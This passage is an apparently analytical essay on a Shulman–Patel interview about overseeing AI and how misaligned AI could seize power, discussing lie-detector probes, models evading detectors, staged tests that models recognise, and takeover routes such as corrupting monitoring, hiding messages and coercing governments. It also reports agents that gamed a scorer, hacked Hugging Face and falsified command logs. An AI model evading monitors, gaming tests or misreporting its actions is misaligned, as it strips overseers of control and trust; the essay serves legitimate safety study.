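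If AIs do all the monitoring, they could all stop monitoring at once. Shulman wanted people to read a random sample of the AI's work and train on what they found. If a share *p* of independent outputs contains some forbidden act, and reviewers always recognise it, the chance of finding at least one in *n* outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an act that occurs in 0.1 percent of outputs, a sample of 1,000 gives

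1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

If an act occurs once in a million outputs, the chance of seeing it is only 0.1 percent, and reviewers would have to read about three million outputs to raise that to 95 percent. Reviewers might also miss forbidden acts in the outputs they read. If they recognised only half of them, the 63 percent chance would fall to 39 percent.

Shulman contrasted this with policing. If the police solved one crime in a million, criminals would ignore them. But when reviewers catch an AI misbehaving, gradient descent adjusts its weights, which changes every copy the company later runs from them. Training changes what the AI is inclined to do, whether or not it fears punishment. Reviewers who read a thousand outputs can therefore influence billions of others.

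This works best against behavior that occurs often. But an act that occurs once in a million outputs would still occur about a thousand times in a billion, and a single successful attack on the company's servers might be enough.

Unlike a staged test, random sampling lets reviewers choose outputs after the AI has produced them, so the AI cannot know in advance which ones they will read. This is a good safeguard for ordinary work such as writing code, but much less useful against a takeover, because it could be too late by the time anyone read the record. Developers therefore have to stage an opportunity for takeover beforehand, and a capable AI may recognise that it is staged.

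Suppose an AI would misbehave in 1 percent of real opportunities. A thousand staged opportunities would almost certainly reveal the misbehaviour if the AI couldn't tell them from real ones. If it recognised 99 of every 100 as staged and behaved well in those, the chance of seeing any misbehaviour would drop to about 10 percent.

Evidence suggests that models do recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

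Shulman had anticipated this problem. He suggested asking the AI what would convince it that an opportunity was real, such as the information it received passing certain consistency checks. Researchers would then look for the pattern inside the network that represents "the checks have passed", switch it on artificially, and see whether the AI misbehaved. This method, called relaxed adversarial training, works only if researchers can find the right pattern.

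### Yudkowsky's doubt about reading motives

Patel said Yudkowsky considered this implausible. As Patel described the objection, researchers could barely tell what a couple of neurons were doing, while a large model may represent each piece of text with tens of thousands of numbers. It was therefore unclear how they could distinguish an AI that had learned not to lie from one that had learned not to get caught. Patel added that a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so there may be no "conquer the world" neuron.

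Shulman found Yudkowsky's argument hard to answer because it was not fully explicit. He mainly replied that a lie detector doesn't require a complete understanding of the network. Ordinary training improves a network's answers but doesn't push it to hide how it reached them, just as our brains didn't evolve to resist scanners. He made an exception for an AI that could manipulate its own training, but thought this unlikely to be the main problem.

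A neural lie detector usually means a *probe*, a small program that reads the network's internal activity. The simplest kind takes the numbers h₁ to hₙ at one point in the network, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

estimated chance of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Researchers choose the weights and the constant b by training the probe on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. Because the probe combines thousands of numbers, it can work even if no single neuron is devoted to lying. Shulman also mentioned early work by Collin Burns, who had found internal patterns associated with truth and falsehood without using labelled examples.

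Later work supports Shulman on this point. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90 percent on versions trained to reason. By repeatedly finding a pattern that indicated deception, removing it and looking for another, the researchers found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns. A detector can therefore use many signals, but one that relies on a single pattern could miss lies that show up in others.

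Yudkowsky had also argued that people struggle to judge which alignment researcher is right. Shulman answered that people can often check a result without understanding the method. For example, they could give an AI the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and train it to break through the security to make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appeared, they would know the security had failed, even if nobody could work out how.

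### Training models to beat the detector

Patel compared the plan to giving a person an electric shock whenever a polygraph registers a lie, and asked whether the person would just become a better liar. Shulman replied that a polygraph measures bodily signs that people can learn to control. He also thought developers should test directly whether training could defeat a neural detector.

In his proposed experiment, developers train an AI to persuade an audience of claims that the developers can later check, such as that a certain company will succeed or that a program has no backdoor (a hidden way in). They reward the AI for slipping a backdoor past the audience and penalize it if it gets caught. This gives researchers as many examples as they need of an AI doing its best to deceive, which they use to build a detector. They then keep training the AI to evade the detector. If the detector eventually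 fails, governments and companies know not to rely on it and can try to build a better one.

Shulman's simplest version was to train an AI to say that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that after enough training, an AI trained this way might come to believe the claim, or repeat it by reflex without any sense of saying something false. The detector would then be right to report no lie. The backdoor version is better because the AI probably has to know about the backdoor to build and hide it.

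Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment close to Shulman's. They built 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything has gone wrong, and the assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They simulated raters who preferred lies unless a detector exposed them, giving an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

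If the detector catches a fixed share d of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which is more than 1 only if d is below a third. Honesty should therefore win easily against a detector that catches 60 percent of lies. But under a training method that let models try out their own answers, over 85 percent of answers became deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of the lies in the original conversations. The models had learned to tell the kinds of lies it missed. With a detector that caught 95 percent, only 8 percent of answers were lies.

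Two other conditions favoured honesty. With realistic detectors, deception stayed below 25 percent when models learned from fixed pairs of answers and couldn't experiment. It also fell when training kept models close to an earlier honest version. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of training so developers can check whether a model has learned to evade the first.

The experiment used small Llama models and a single set of conversations. Detection was also easier than it would be in Shulman's version, because the detector always read the original network's activity as that network processed the answers. A model could avoid detection only by changing its wording. If gradient descent could also change the activity that the detector reads, Shulman's point about networks not learning to hide would no longer apply.

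### How well detectors worked in 2025 and 2026

Most early successes involved models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this with lying that models had learned in training. They trained 13 models to conceal something. One believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The team checked that the models' written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and tested some models on unfamiliar tasks to see whether the belief still affected their answers.

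They scored detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing scores 50 percent:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Pattern of yes/no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

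A separate AI that judged the models' written reasoning scored 82 percent on those trained to lie. That score overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that today's strategically deceptive models mostly state their intention in words. Reading their reasoning is useful as long as they do this, but a detector tested on such models might fail on one that could plan without writing anything down.

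Across 31 models that lied when instructed to, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. Cooney and colleagues could not say whether this also holds for lies learned in training. They also found an error in the published code for a well-known 2025 probe from Apollo Research. After they corrected the error, the probe's catch rate fell from 96 percent to 73 percent, with the threshold set to give 1 percent false alarms.

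They concluded that detectors could not support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95 percent confidence". They still thought detectors might help as one of several methods of examining a model. They had not trained any of their models against the detectors, and they consider doing so an important next step.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported in *Telling FIBS* (2026) much better results with models that hide a goal. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, in most of which the text itself showed whether the final answer was false. Their best probes also read several layers of the network and many words at once, while Cooney and colleagues' probes read one layer.

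In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but one of them was lying. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so nobody could have identified the lie from the text alone. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Because the two networks were trained differently, the probe may have detected differences unrelated to lying, but in another test the probes also distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with high accuracy. This is good evidence for Shulman's claim that a network's activity can reveal something its words do not.

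A false alarm rate of 3 percent is still high if lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 statements were lies, the probe would catch 94 of them but also flag about 3,000 honest statements, so only about 3 percent of the flagged statements would be lies. Developers could use the probe to decide what to examine more closely, but not to prove that a model lied. *AgentDecept* (2026) cites research showing that detector performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. It also cites warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to what a model believes.

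### An AI with the wrong goals that won't lie

Training might also succeed only in part. Shulman described an AI that wants a somewhat different future from the one its users want, but has a strong aversion to lying. It might press a button that would bring about a takeover, but it would still refuse many of the steps needed to carry one out, such as giving its supervisors false reports.

Shulman thought such rules might be easier to teach than good goals. People can often see at once whether someone has lied, stolen or hit another person, but it may take years to learn whether a plan was good for society. The AI also doesn't need to share its makers' exact values. A developer who tells white lies to spare friends' feelings might still want an AI that never tells them, because the AI's work would then be easier to check.

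Patel compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics and to asking a genie for a wish, where the wording always leaves a loophole. Shulman called the three laws terrible and agreed that his approach involved plugging some loopholes. But he argued that the rules only have to rule out enough plans to keep the AI from finding an acceptable route to a takeover while people use it to improve lie detectors and train better successors.

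However, the loopholes could be large. An AI that never says anything it believes is false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were not designed to detect misleading but true statements, so such an AI might deceive people without breaking its own rule or being detected.

A rule learned in training may also be easy to remove. Shulman mentioned someone who had reversed GPT's progressive political leanings with a little extra training. AI companies had also described how versions of their models willingly helped users plan atrocities before learning ethical rules. If an aversion to lying is equally easy to change, anyone who controls the training can remove it. Shulman noted that a misaligned AI with that control might remove the aversion, but might also want to keep it.

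## How misaligned AI could take power

Part 2 of the interview starts from the assumption that alignment has failed. Patel asked how AI systems with hostile motives could overpower humanity. Shulman said people seldom answer this in detail, and that this vagueness is an obstacle to persuading some sceptics. He argued that if an event is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch a few ways it could happen, just as one can draw samples from a probability distribution.

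Patel raised an objection he thought Yudkowsky might make. A strong chess program will almost certainly beat you, but you can't predict its moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. Shulman answered that people can still say that strong players win by building a better position and later converting it into captures and checks. Similarly, he said, nobody can name the software flaw a future AI would exploit, but people know a fair amount about hacking, robots and power politics. They can use that knowledge to ask what an AI could achieve by these means if it were at least as good at politics as successful human politicians.

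The chess comparison also assumes equal forces at the start. A grandmaster who gives up a queen and both rooks will lose to a competent amateur, and an AI similarly starts without an army, on computers that other people own. A description of a takeover therefore has to explain how the AI gets its first resources.

### Control of the computers

Shulman argues that the decisive loss of control would come well before any robot fired a weapon. An AI that is already directing robots to shoot people must have done many things its developers would have penalised, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls are software running on computers, including the program that adjusts the network's weights, the lie detectors and the limits on what the AI can do online. An AI that took over those computers could change the controls so that they no longer corrected its behaviour.

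A misaligned AI might break into the servers it runs on, or leave weaknesses for later use when developers ask it to help design the next AI or the software around it. Afterwards, everything could appear to go well. Supervisors would read good reports, companies would think they were curing diseases, and governments would think they were keeping up with their rivals. Shulman compared this to a Potemkin village, a false front put up to impress visitors.

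Shulman said the AI would not then have to escape to other computers, although Patel assumed it would. There are a limited number of giant server farms, and people know where they are, so an AI that had corrupted its supervision might do better to stay and let people supply it with chips and electricity.

Patel asked how AIs that were supposed to police one another would coordinate. Shulman thought people would struggle to stop the AIs from communicating, since the AIs could encrypt messages or hide them in web pages and scientific papers written for other purposes.

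Patel hoped that developers would at least not give one AI full access to every robot. Shulman replied that in this scenario AI has also designed the software that restricts access. As an example of how this could happen, Patel said that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had given himself secret access to every Unix machine, though Patel warned that he didn't remember the details. Thompson claimed less than that in a lecture published in 1984, where he described a doctored version of a tool that programmers use to build software. The tool could add a hidden way into a program that nobody would find by reading the program's source code. The example still supports Shulman's point, because people who inspect AI-written code will probably use tools that AI also helped to write.

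To keep deceiving its supervisors, an AI has to corrupt every check, including any it doesn't know about. Developers could keep some test equipment offline, or let a government or a rival company examine the system with its own tools. Corrupting every check looks most plausible at a company that has delegated both its research and its security to the same family of models.

### Waiting for people to build the robots

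An AI that has reached this point could wait while people went on building automated factories that they believed they controlled. Eventually a government would give an order to its largely automated army, and the army would not obey. Shulman said that even a country without robot soldiers would be in trouble, because AI would be running its industry.

Patel asked why anyone would permit a robot army. Shulman answered that the great powers distrust one another and that none would want to fall behind in a rapid industrial expansion. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back, but as its rivals catch up, it may decide that they are more dangerous than its own machines.

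The patient route therefore requires that the AI has already corrupted its supervision, that robots can do most industrial and military work, and that governments have handed that work over to them. It could fail if armed forces kept people in essential jobs, or if some weapons ran on equipment that AI had never touched.

It could also fail because the secret comes out. Suppose people have a fixed chance *q* of discovering the plot each month. The chance that it stays secret for *m* months is

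(1 − q)^m.

If q, the monthly chance of discovery, is 5 percent, the secret has a 74 percent chance of lasting six months but only a 9 percent chance of lasting four years. If robots multiply as slowly at first as they do in Binder's model, people have much more time to notice. If corrupted monitoring lowers q to 0.5 percent, the secret has a 79 percent chance of lasting four years. The patient route thus depends on how fast the robots multiply and how thoroughly the AI has corrupted its supervisors' monitoring.

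Shulman said some AIs might not wait, because developers might discover them during the delay or replace them with a newer generation that had different goals.

### Acting with little equipment

An AI that acts early has few machines of its own, so Shulman expected it to favour methods that need mainly knowledge, such as theft. North Korea's hackers, though far weaker than those of the United States or China, already steal money around the world to fund their government. Patel doubted that an AI could get through the paperwork of the financial system. Shulman agreed that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not buy a national army, but said the money could pay people to carry out physical tasks without knowing who had hired them.

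An AI could also gain power by threatening mass harm. Shulman thought biological weapons required less heavy equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. If an AI showed that it could kill most of a country's people, the government might hesitate to destroy the AI's servers, much as governments hesitate to attack a nuclear power. Patel thought leaders should accept even terrible losses rather than surrender to an AI that planned to take everything. Shulman answered that the leaders would be choosing between certain death and a promise of good treatment that might be true.

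The AI could also offer rewards. A country behind in the AI race might provide land, workers and server farms in exchange for technology that would let it catch up. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman said each government would fear that another might take the deal first, and that the AI could threaten individual leaders as well as make them offers. Patel himself then gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing southern segregationists that he was on their side, then acted against them as president.

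Better weapons would reduce the number of allies an AI needed. Shulman recalled that American forces inflicted losses at a ratio of something like 100 to 1 in the initial fighting of the two Iraq wars, largely because their weapons were accurate. He thought AI could improve the aim of an ally's existing weapons and find nuclear submarines that now rely on hiding. But the American advantage also came from expensive aircraft and missiles, and a poor ally would have few of either.

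Patel suggested that superhuman propaganda could destroy a country's morale. Shulman replied that people resist persuasion, so propaganda might make the difference in a close conflict but was not all-powerful. As in his account of industry, he avoided relying on speculative technology, such as the organisms engineered to do physical work that Yudkowsky had discussed.

Physical dependence is the early route's greatest weakness. Large server farms are easy to find, and a very large model can't just hide on somebody's gaming computer. In Shulman's example, the model's weights take up 80 terabytes, while a leading chip of 2023 had 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Keeping the whole model in that memory would take

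80,000 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes = 1,000 chips.

Smaller models could keep many of a larger AI's skills, especially for a narrow job such as controlling a vehicle. Still, Shulman thought an AI would be most vulnerable at the start and would therefore prefer to stay hidden if it could.

An AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would lose its own supplies. To survive, it would need what Shulman called a seed, a set of facilities able to rebuild industry without people. He described this as a very extreme technological demand. Once such seeds existed, the threat of mutual destruction might no longer deter an AI whose goals didn't depend on any one copy surviving.

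Shulman didn't fully resolve a problem this creates for the early route. An AI that doesn't yet have a seed would wreck its own plans by carrying out its worst threat, so a government might call its bluff. Once the AI has a seed, it needs threats less. A bluff might still work on frightened leaders, particularly if the AI expected people to delete it anyway.

AI models have improved since 2023 at some of the skills a takeover would require. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put success rates at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025, though the institute thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. Evidence on biology is weaker. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153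 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks using the internet, with or without AI. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial is reassuring about untrained people using the models of that time, but it provides little evidence about a far more capable AI that could hire experienced scientists.

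### Conquerors and their local allies

Shulman took his main historical comparison from an OpenAI employee's writing on the Spanish conquerors of the Americas. With better weapons, a small force could win local battles, though it would have lost if the whole population had fought it at once. Its victories made it a rallying point for groups that already resented their rulers. Shulman said that locals made up the overwhelming majority of the army that overthrew the Aztecs, and that the Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too.

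The archaeologist David Carballo, who has studied Tlaxcala for twenty years, largely agrees in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The Tlaxcaltecs, who had held out against the Aztec empire for decades, supplied the Spanish with tens of thousands of warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. They expected the victors to collect taxes and leave local politics and religion alone, as victorious cities in their world did, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that ruled directly. A government could make the same mistake if it bargained with AI and assumed that the AI would behave like familiar powers. Tlaxcala did, however, secure partial self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century.

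The historian Matthew Restall gives the Spaniards much less credit. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of his *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall argues that Tlaxcaltecs chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre they carried out on the way. He describes the final siege as a war among local noble factions that Hernán Cortés and his captains did not control. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers Cortés a mediocre and incredibly lucky captain, and smallpox brought from Europe also contributed to the conquest.

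If Restall is right, the conquest is poor evidence that a brilliant outsider can manipulate local factions, but it may be stronger evidence that factions can ruin themselves without much manipulation. Each group had sensible reasons to use the Spaniards against its enemies, yet Spain ended up ruling the country.

Patel added the example of the British East India Company. In *William Dalrymple on 'The Anarchy'* (The Hindu, 2019), the historian says technology was only part of the reason for its success. There were never more than 2,000 British traders in India in that period. Indian soldiers did most of the fighting, and Indian bankers paid for it. The Jagat Seths, the country's richest bankers, offered Robert Clive £2 million to overthrow the ruler of Bengal. A review on the LSE's blog likewise attributes the Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 mainly to betrayal by the ruler's general.

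Money and legal privileges also mattered. The India Forum's *What Made the East India Company So Successful?* (2022) criticises Dalrymple for leaving out a Mughal order of 1717 that exempted the Company's goods from customs duties. The Company's employees abused this privilege for their private trade, and the resulting dispute led to Plassey. After another victory in 1764, the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's land taxes and used the revenue to buy the goods it sold in Europe. *Rethinking the origins of British India* (Roy, 2013) also counts taxable resources and the strategies of the Company's rivals among the causes of its success. The closest parallel for AI may therefore be a slow process in which AI gains access and income legally, long before anyone sees it as a rival government.

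The Company also came close to losing. In 1780 it was bankrupt and had suffered two major defeats. Dalrymple thinks that Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas would have beaten it if they had attacked together. Their alliance broke down, and the Marathas later helped the Company destroy Mysore. This supports Shulman's point about divided opponents, but it also shows that the outcome depended heavily on decisions that could have been different.

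People remember these cases because the outsiders won. Cortés later led expeditions to Honduras and California that, in Restall's view, showed his incompetence. An estimate of how often a small, advanced force succeeds would have to include such failures. The conquerors also had a home their opponents couldn't reach, whereas a government can send police to a data centre.

Patel's counterexamples were Vietnam and Afghanistan, where much poorer fighters outlasted the American military. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars but failed to suppress resistance among the population, partly because ethics, law and concern for their reputation limited what they would do. An AI might have no such limits, and it could watch people through billions of phones and cameras. He concluded that people could not rely on an insurgency to reverse a takeover.

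That argument seems right for a country whose government has already surrendered to AI. It is less convincing while the AI is still trying to win, because mass surveillance needs working networks and people or robots to act on what the cameras show. Vietnam and Afghanistan are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to gain control than of whether a ruler with a robot police force could keep it.

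### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety groups examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

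OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board on a system they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

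Their apparent motive was narrow. They had already found a way to produce the correct answer to every task, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't actually implemented that check.

The incident is strong evidence for Shulman's view of coordination. Separate agents found each other, divided up the work and followed instructions from an organiser that sent hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. This fits his guess that AIs may not care much about individual copies. However, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of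 the activity. The incident therefore shows that copies of one model can cooperate, but it provides much less evidence about whether AIs from different companies would.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the cases the researchers saw were small and easy to notice, and Greenblatt said the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But people read the same transcripts as the scorer, so an agent that learns to fool the scorer may also fool people. This is a small version of Shulman's decisive step, in which supervisors can no longer trust their own monitoring.

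The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of this shows that they wanted power over people or could have held it. They depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, and the investigators' report describes one that called the attack malicious and refused to take part.

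For their investigation, the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they called the agents often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. That break-in may matter more for Shulman's argument than the attack on Hugging Face, because developers supervise their AI on their own systems.

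In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra was more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She described a route much like Shulman's, in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, corrupt its monitoring and recruit newer models, until they control the company and governments depend on its systems. She expected agents to be able to take the first step within six months. One reader offered a simpler explanation for the incident, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found secrecy and teamwork useful.

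Both readings could be true, since an AI could start hiding things to pass a test and later do so for a larger purpose. But Cotra's 50 percent is an impression, not a measurement, and she is a former colleague of Shulman's who had long held similar views. The incident is evidence mainly about the early steps of her route, and very little about the last one, where AI acquires weapons or authority. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

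### Other accounts of how people could lose power

In a 2025 study, researchers at the research institute RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team first hypothesized that no scenario could be shown to be a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They concluded that even launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. They found engineered pandemics to be a plausible threat, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. They also found that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable if it secretly arranged the production of powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale.

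The RAND team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to carry on without people. These are close to the obstacles Shulman discussed, and the last is his problem of the seed. But a takeover doesn't require extinction. An AI that threatened to kill a tenth of humanity might get its way without killing anyone, so RAND's doubts about extinction apply only partly to Shulman's scenarios.

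Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that ability is different from power, and that organisations will not let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They expect this to take decades in many areas. Meanwhile, people can limit each system's access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other machines.

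In Shulman's patient scenario, an AI passes all those earlier tests on purpose, so a good record would not prove it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is stronger, because it would give people more time to discover a plot. The Hugging Face attack complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI gave its agents a shared system that did not keep their activity separate, which suggests that companies may neglect ordinary precautions, but also that such precautions would have prevented some of the damage.

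People could also lose power without any AI plotting to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve them, even if every AI does what its owner asks. Any company or country that kept people in charge at a higher cost would then be at a competitive disadvantage.

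When Patel raised a similar worry, Shulman answered that loyal AI assistants could protect people who didn't understand the world around them. A president can direct science policy without understanding most of the science, and an AI could explain the choices to an ordinary person in the same way. This helps people know what they want and how to ask for it, but it doesn't by itself give them leverage over a government that no longer needs their work or taxes, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe.

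Loyal AI could also help a few people seize power. Shulman pointed out that even unpopular governments need soldiers, police and officials, who come from the population and expect something in return. If enough soldiers and police refuse to shoot protesters, the government may fall. AI might end that dependence. If developers could set an AI's real motives as easily as they could change a chatbot's behaviour in 2023, whoever chose those motives would have security forces that never changed sides.

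Such a government might also be permanent. Shulman imagined a dictator who programs an AI police force to keep a copy of his own mind in charge forever. If one election in 50 led to a dictatorship of this kind, the chance that a democracy would survive 50 elections is

(1 − 1/50)^50 = 36%.

With an election every four years, that is the chance of lasting two centuries.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worried about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI built with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the best systems. Their proposals include outside audits and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. If alignment only meant obedience, solving it would prevent the takeover Shulman feared most but make a coup easier. Training an AI to refuse its owner, however, would require people to trust its judgement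 about which orders are legitimate.

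## The odds of takeover and the case for slowing down

Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10 percent. He told Patel that he had hoped people would have 40 or 50 years to build a movement and prepare, but only about 15 had passed and AI was already advancing very quickly.

### What the estimate covers

The estimate covers only takeovers by force or deceit. In part 1, Shulman said that such a takeover would make the world much worse than it would otherwise have been, "with a big chance that we're all killed in the process". The estimate therefore includes takeovers that many people survive.

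He left out futures in which humans willingly decide that AIs are people too, or in which most of the population is descended from us, such as genetically modified humans or digital copies of human brains. He thought a joint society of humans and AIs was a good goal. He did not want a permanent class of intelligent beings that others owned and mistreated, especially if it made up almost the whole population.

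The estimate also leaves out disasters caused by AI that obeys its owner, such as a dictator's loyal robot army. Shulman's probability for some AI catastrophe must therefore be higher than his probability for a takeover. He did not say what period the estimate covers or whether it is conditional on somebody building advanced AI.

Patel was surprised that Shulman wasn't more pessimistic after describing takeovers so concretely. Shulman agreed that AIs would have large advantages, because they would be very smart and would run on computers, which people protect much less well than buildings. But he thought misaligned AIs would also have a harder task than any human conspirators in history, because they would have to do excellent work whenever people could check it. For example, they would have to write good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion.

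Patel offered the analogy of a communist spy on the Manhattan Project, who could do useful physics and still pass on secrets. Shulman replied that such a spy wasn't there to sabotage the project, and that supervisors' praise didn't rewire the spy's brain the way training rewires a network. That second difference protects people only while they can judge the AI's work and still control its training.

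### Two chances to avoid a takeover

Shulman thought developers might enter the intelligence explosion with AI whose motives were already roughly right. If not, they might still finish the work on alignment with help from AI they couldn't fully trust, while people checked the results and kept control of the servers. He called this late effort "genuinely terrifying" and expected it to last a few months, though he hoped for longer. When Patel asked how much of a 75 percent chance of avoiding takeover came from each route, Shulman said the two were broadly comparable.

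He didn't put numbers on them. On one simple reading, each supplies half of the 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. The early work then fails in 62.5 percent of cases, and the late effort has to succeed in

37.5 / 62.5 = 60 percent

of those. This is arithmetic, not Shulman's claim. If the chance of a takeover is one in five, the same calculation gives 40/60, or 67 percent.

The 60 percent applies only to cases in which the early work has already failed, and these are probably the difficult ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, with these chances of success:

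| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work succeeds | 65% | 10% | 37.5% |
| Late work would succeed | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The chance of takeover works out to 33 percent, higher than the 25 percent found by multiplying the average failure rates (62.5 percent times 40 percent). This is because 72 percent of the early failures happen when alignment is hard, so the late effort succeeds in only 47 percent of the cases that need it. A company that neglected safety early would probably neglect it later too, which would also raise the chance of takeover above the multiplied figure. Shulman may have allowed for this in his overall estimate, but anyone who estimates the two stages separately and multiplies could easily be too optimistic.

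Shulman was hopeful partly because people can confirm many more results than they can produce, and partly because so little had been tried. In 2023, he said, perhaps a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while thousands or tens of thousands were making AI more capable. Even OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had technical safety teams of only a dozen to a few dozen people. He estimated that less than 1 percent of companies' AI budgets went to safety, so if governments required them to spend half, the share would rise more than fiftyfold. Much of the extra work would be obvious things that nobody had had the staff to do.

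Shulman would also rather give small pieces of the problem to many weaker models than all of it to a brilliant one. A weaker model with a narrow task would find it harder to build something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, alongside its assigned work. Patel doubted that any number of people with IQs of around 110 could have discovered general relativity. Shulman answered that alignment depends more on experiments and engineering than theoretical physics does. He accepted that weaker models would take longer, and said that relying on them was one way to use extra time if developers had it.

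### How other estimates compare

Shulman said Yudkowsky thought AI was at least 95 percent likely to take over and kill everyone. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of an AI disaster at a few percent or less, although some of their predicted dates for AGI were very early. Shulman also discussed surveys of researchers who had published at machine learning conferences. Close to half of them gave around a 10 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and the median was 5 percent. He acknowledged that he saw more risk than the typical expert. He added that small changes in the questions produced very different answers, so most respondents could not have thought very hard about them.

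A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 showed the same problem. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Among those asked about such an outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

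In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in AI safety and other work on existential risk gave much higher estimates. Their median matched the upper end of Shulman's range, though the question they answered also covered extinction from causes other than AI.

| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
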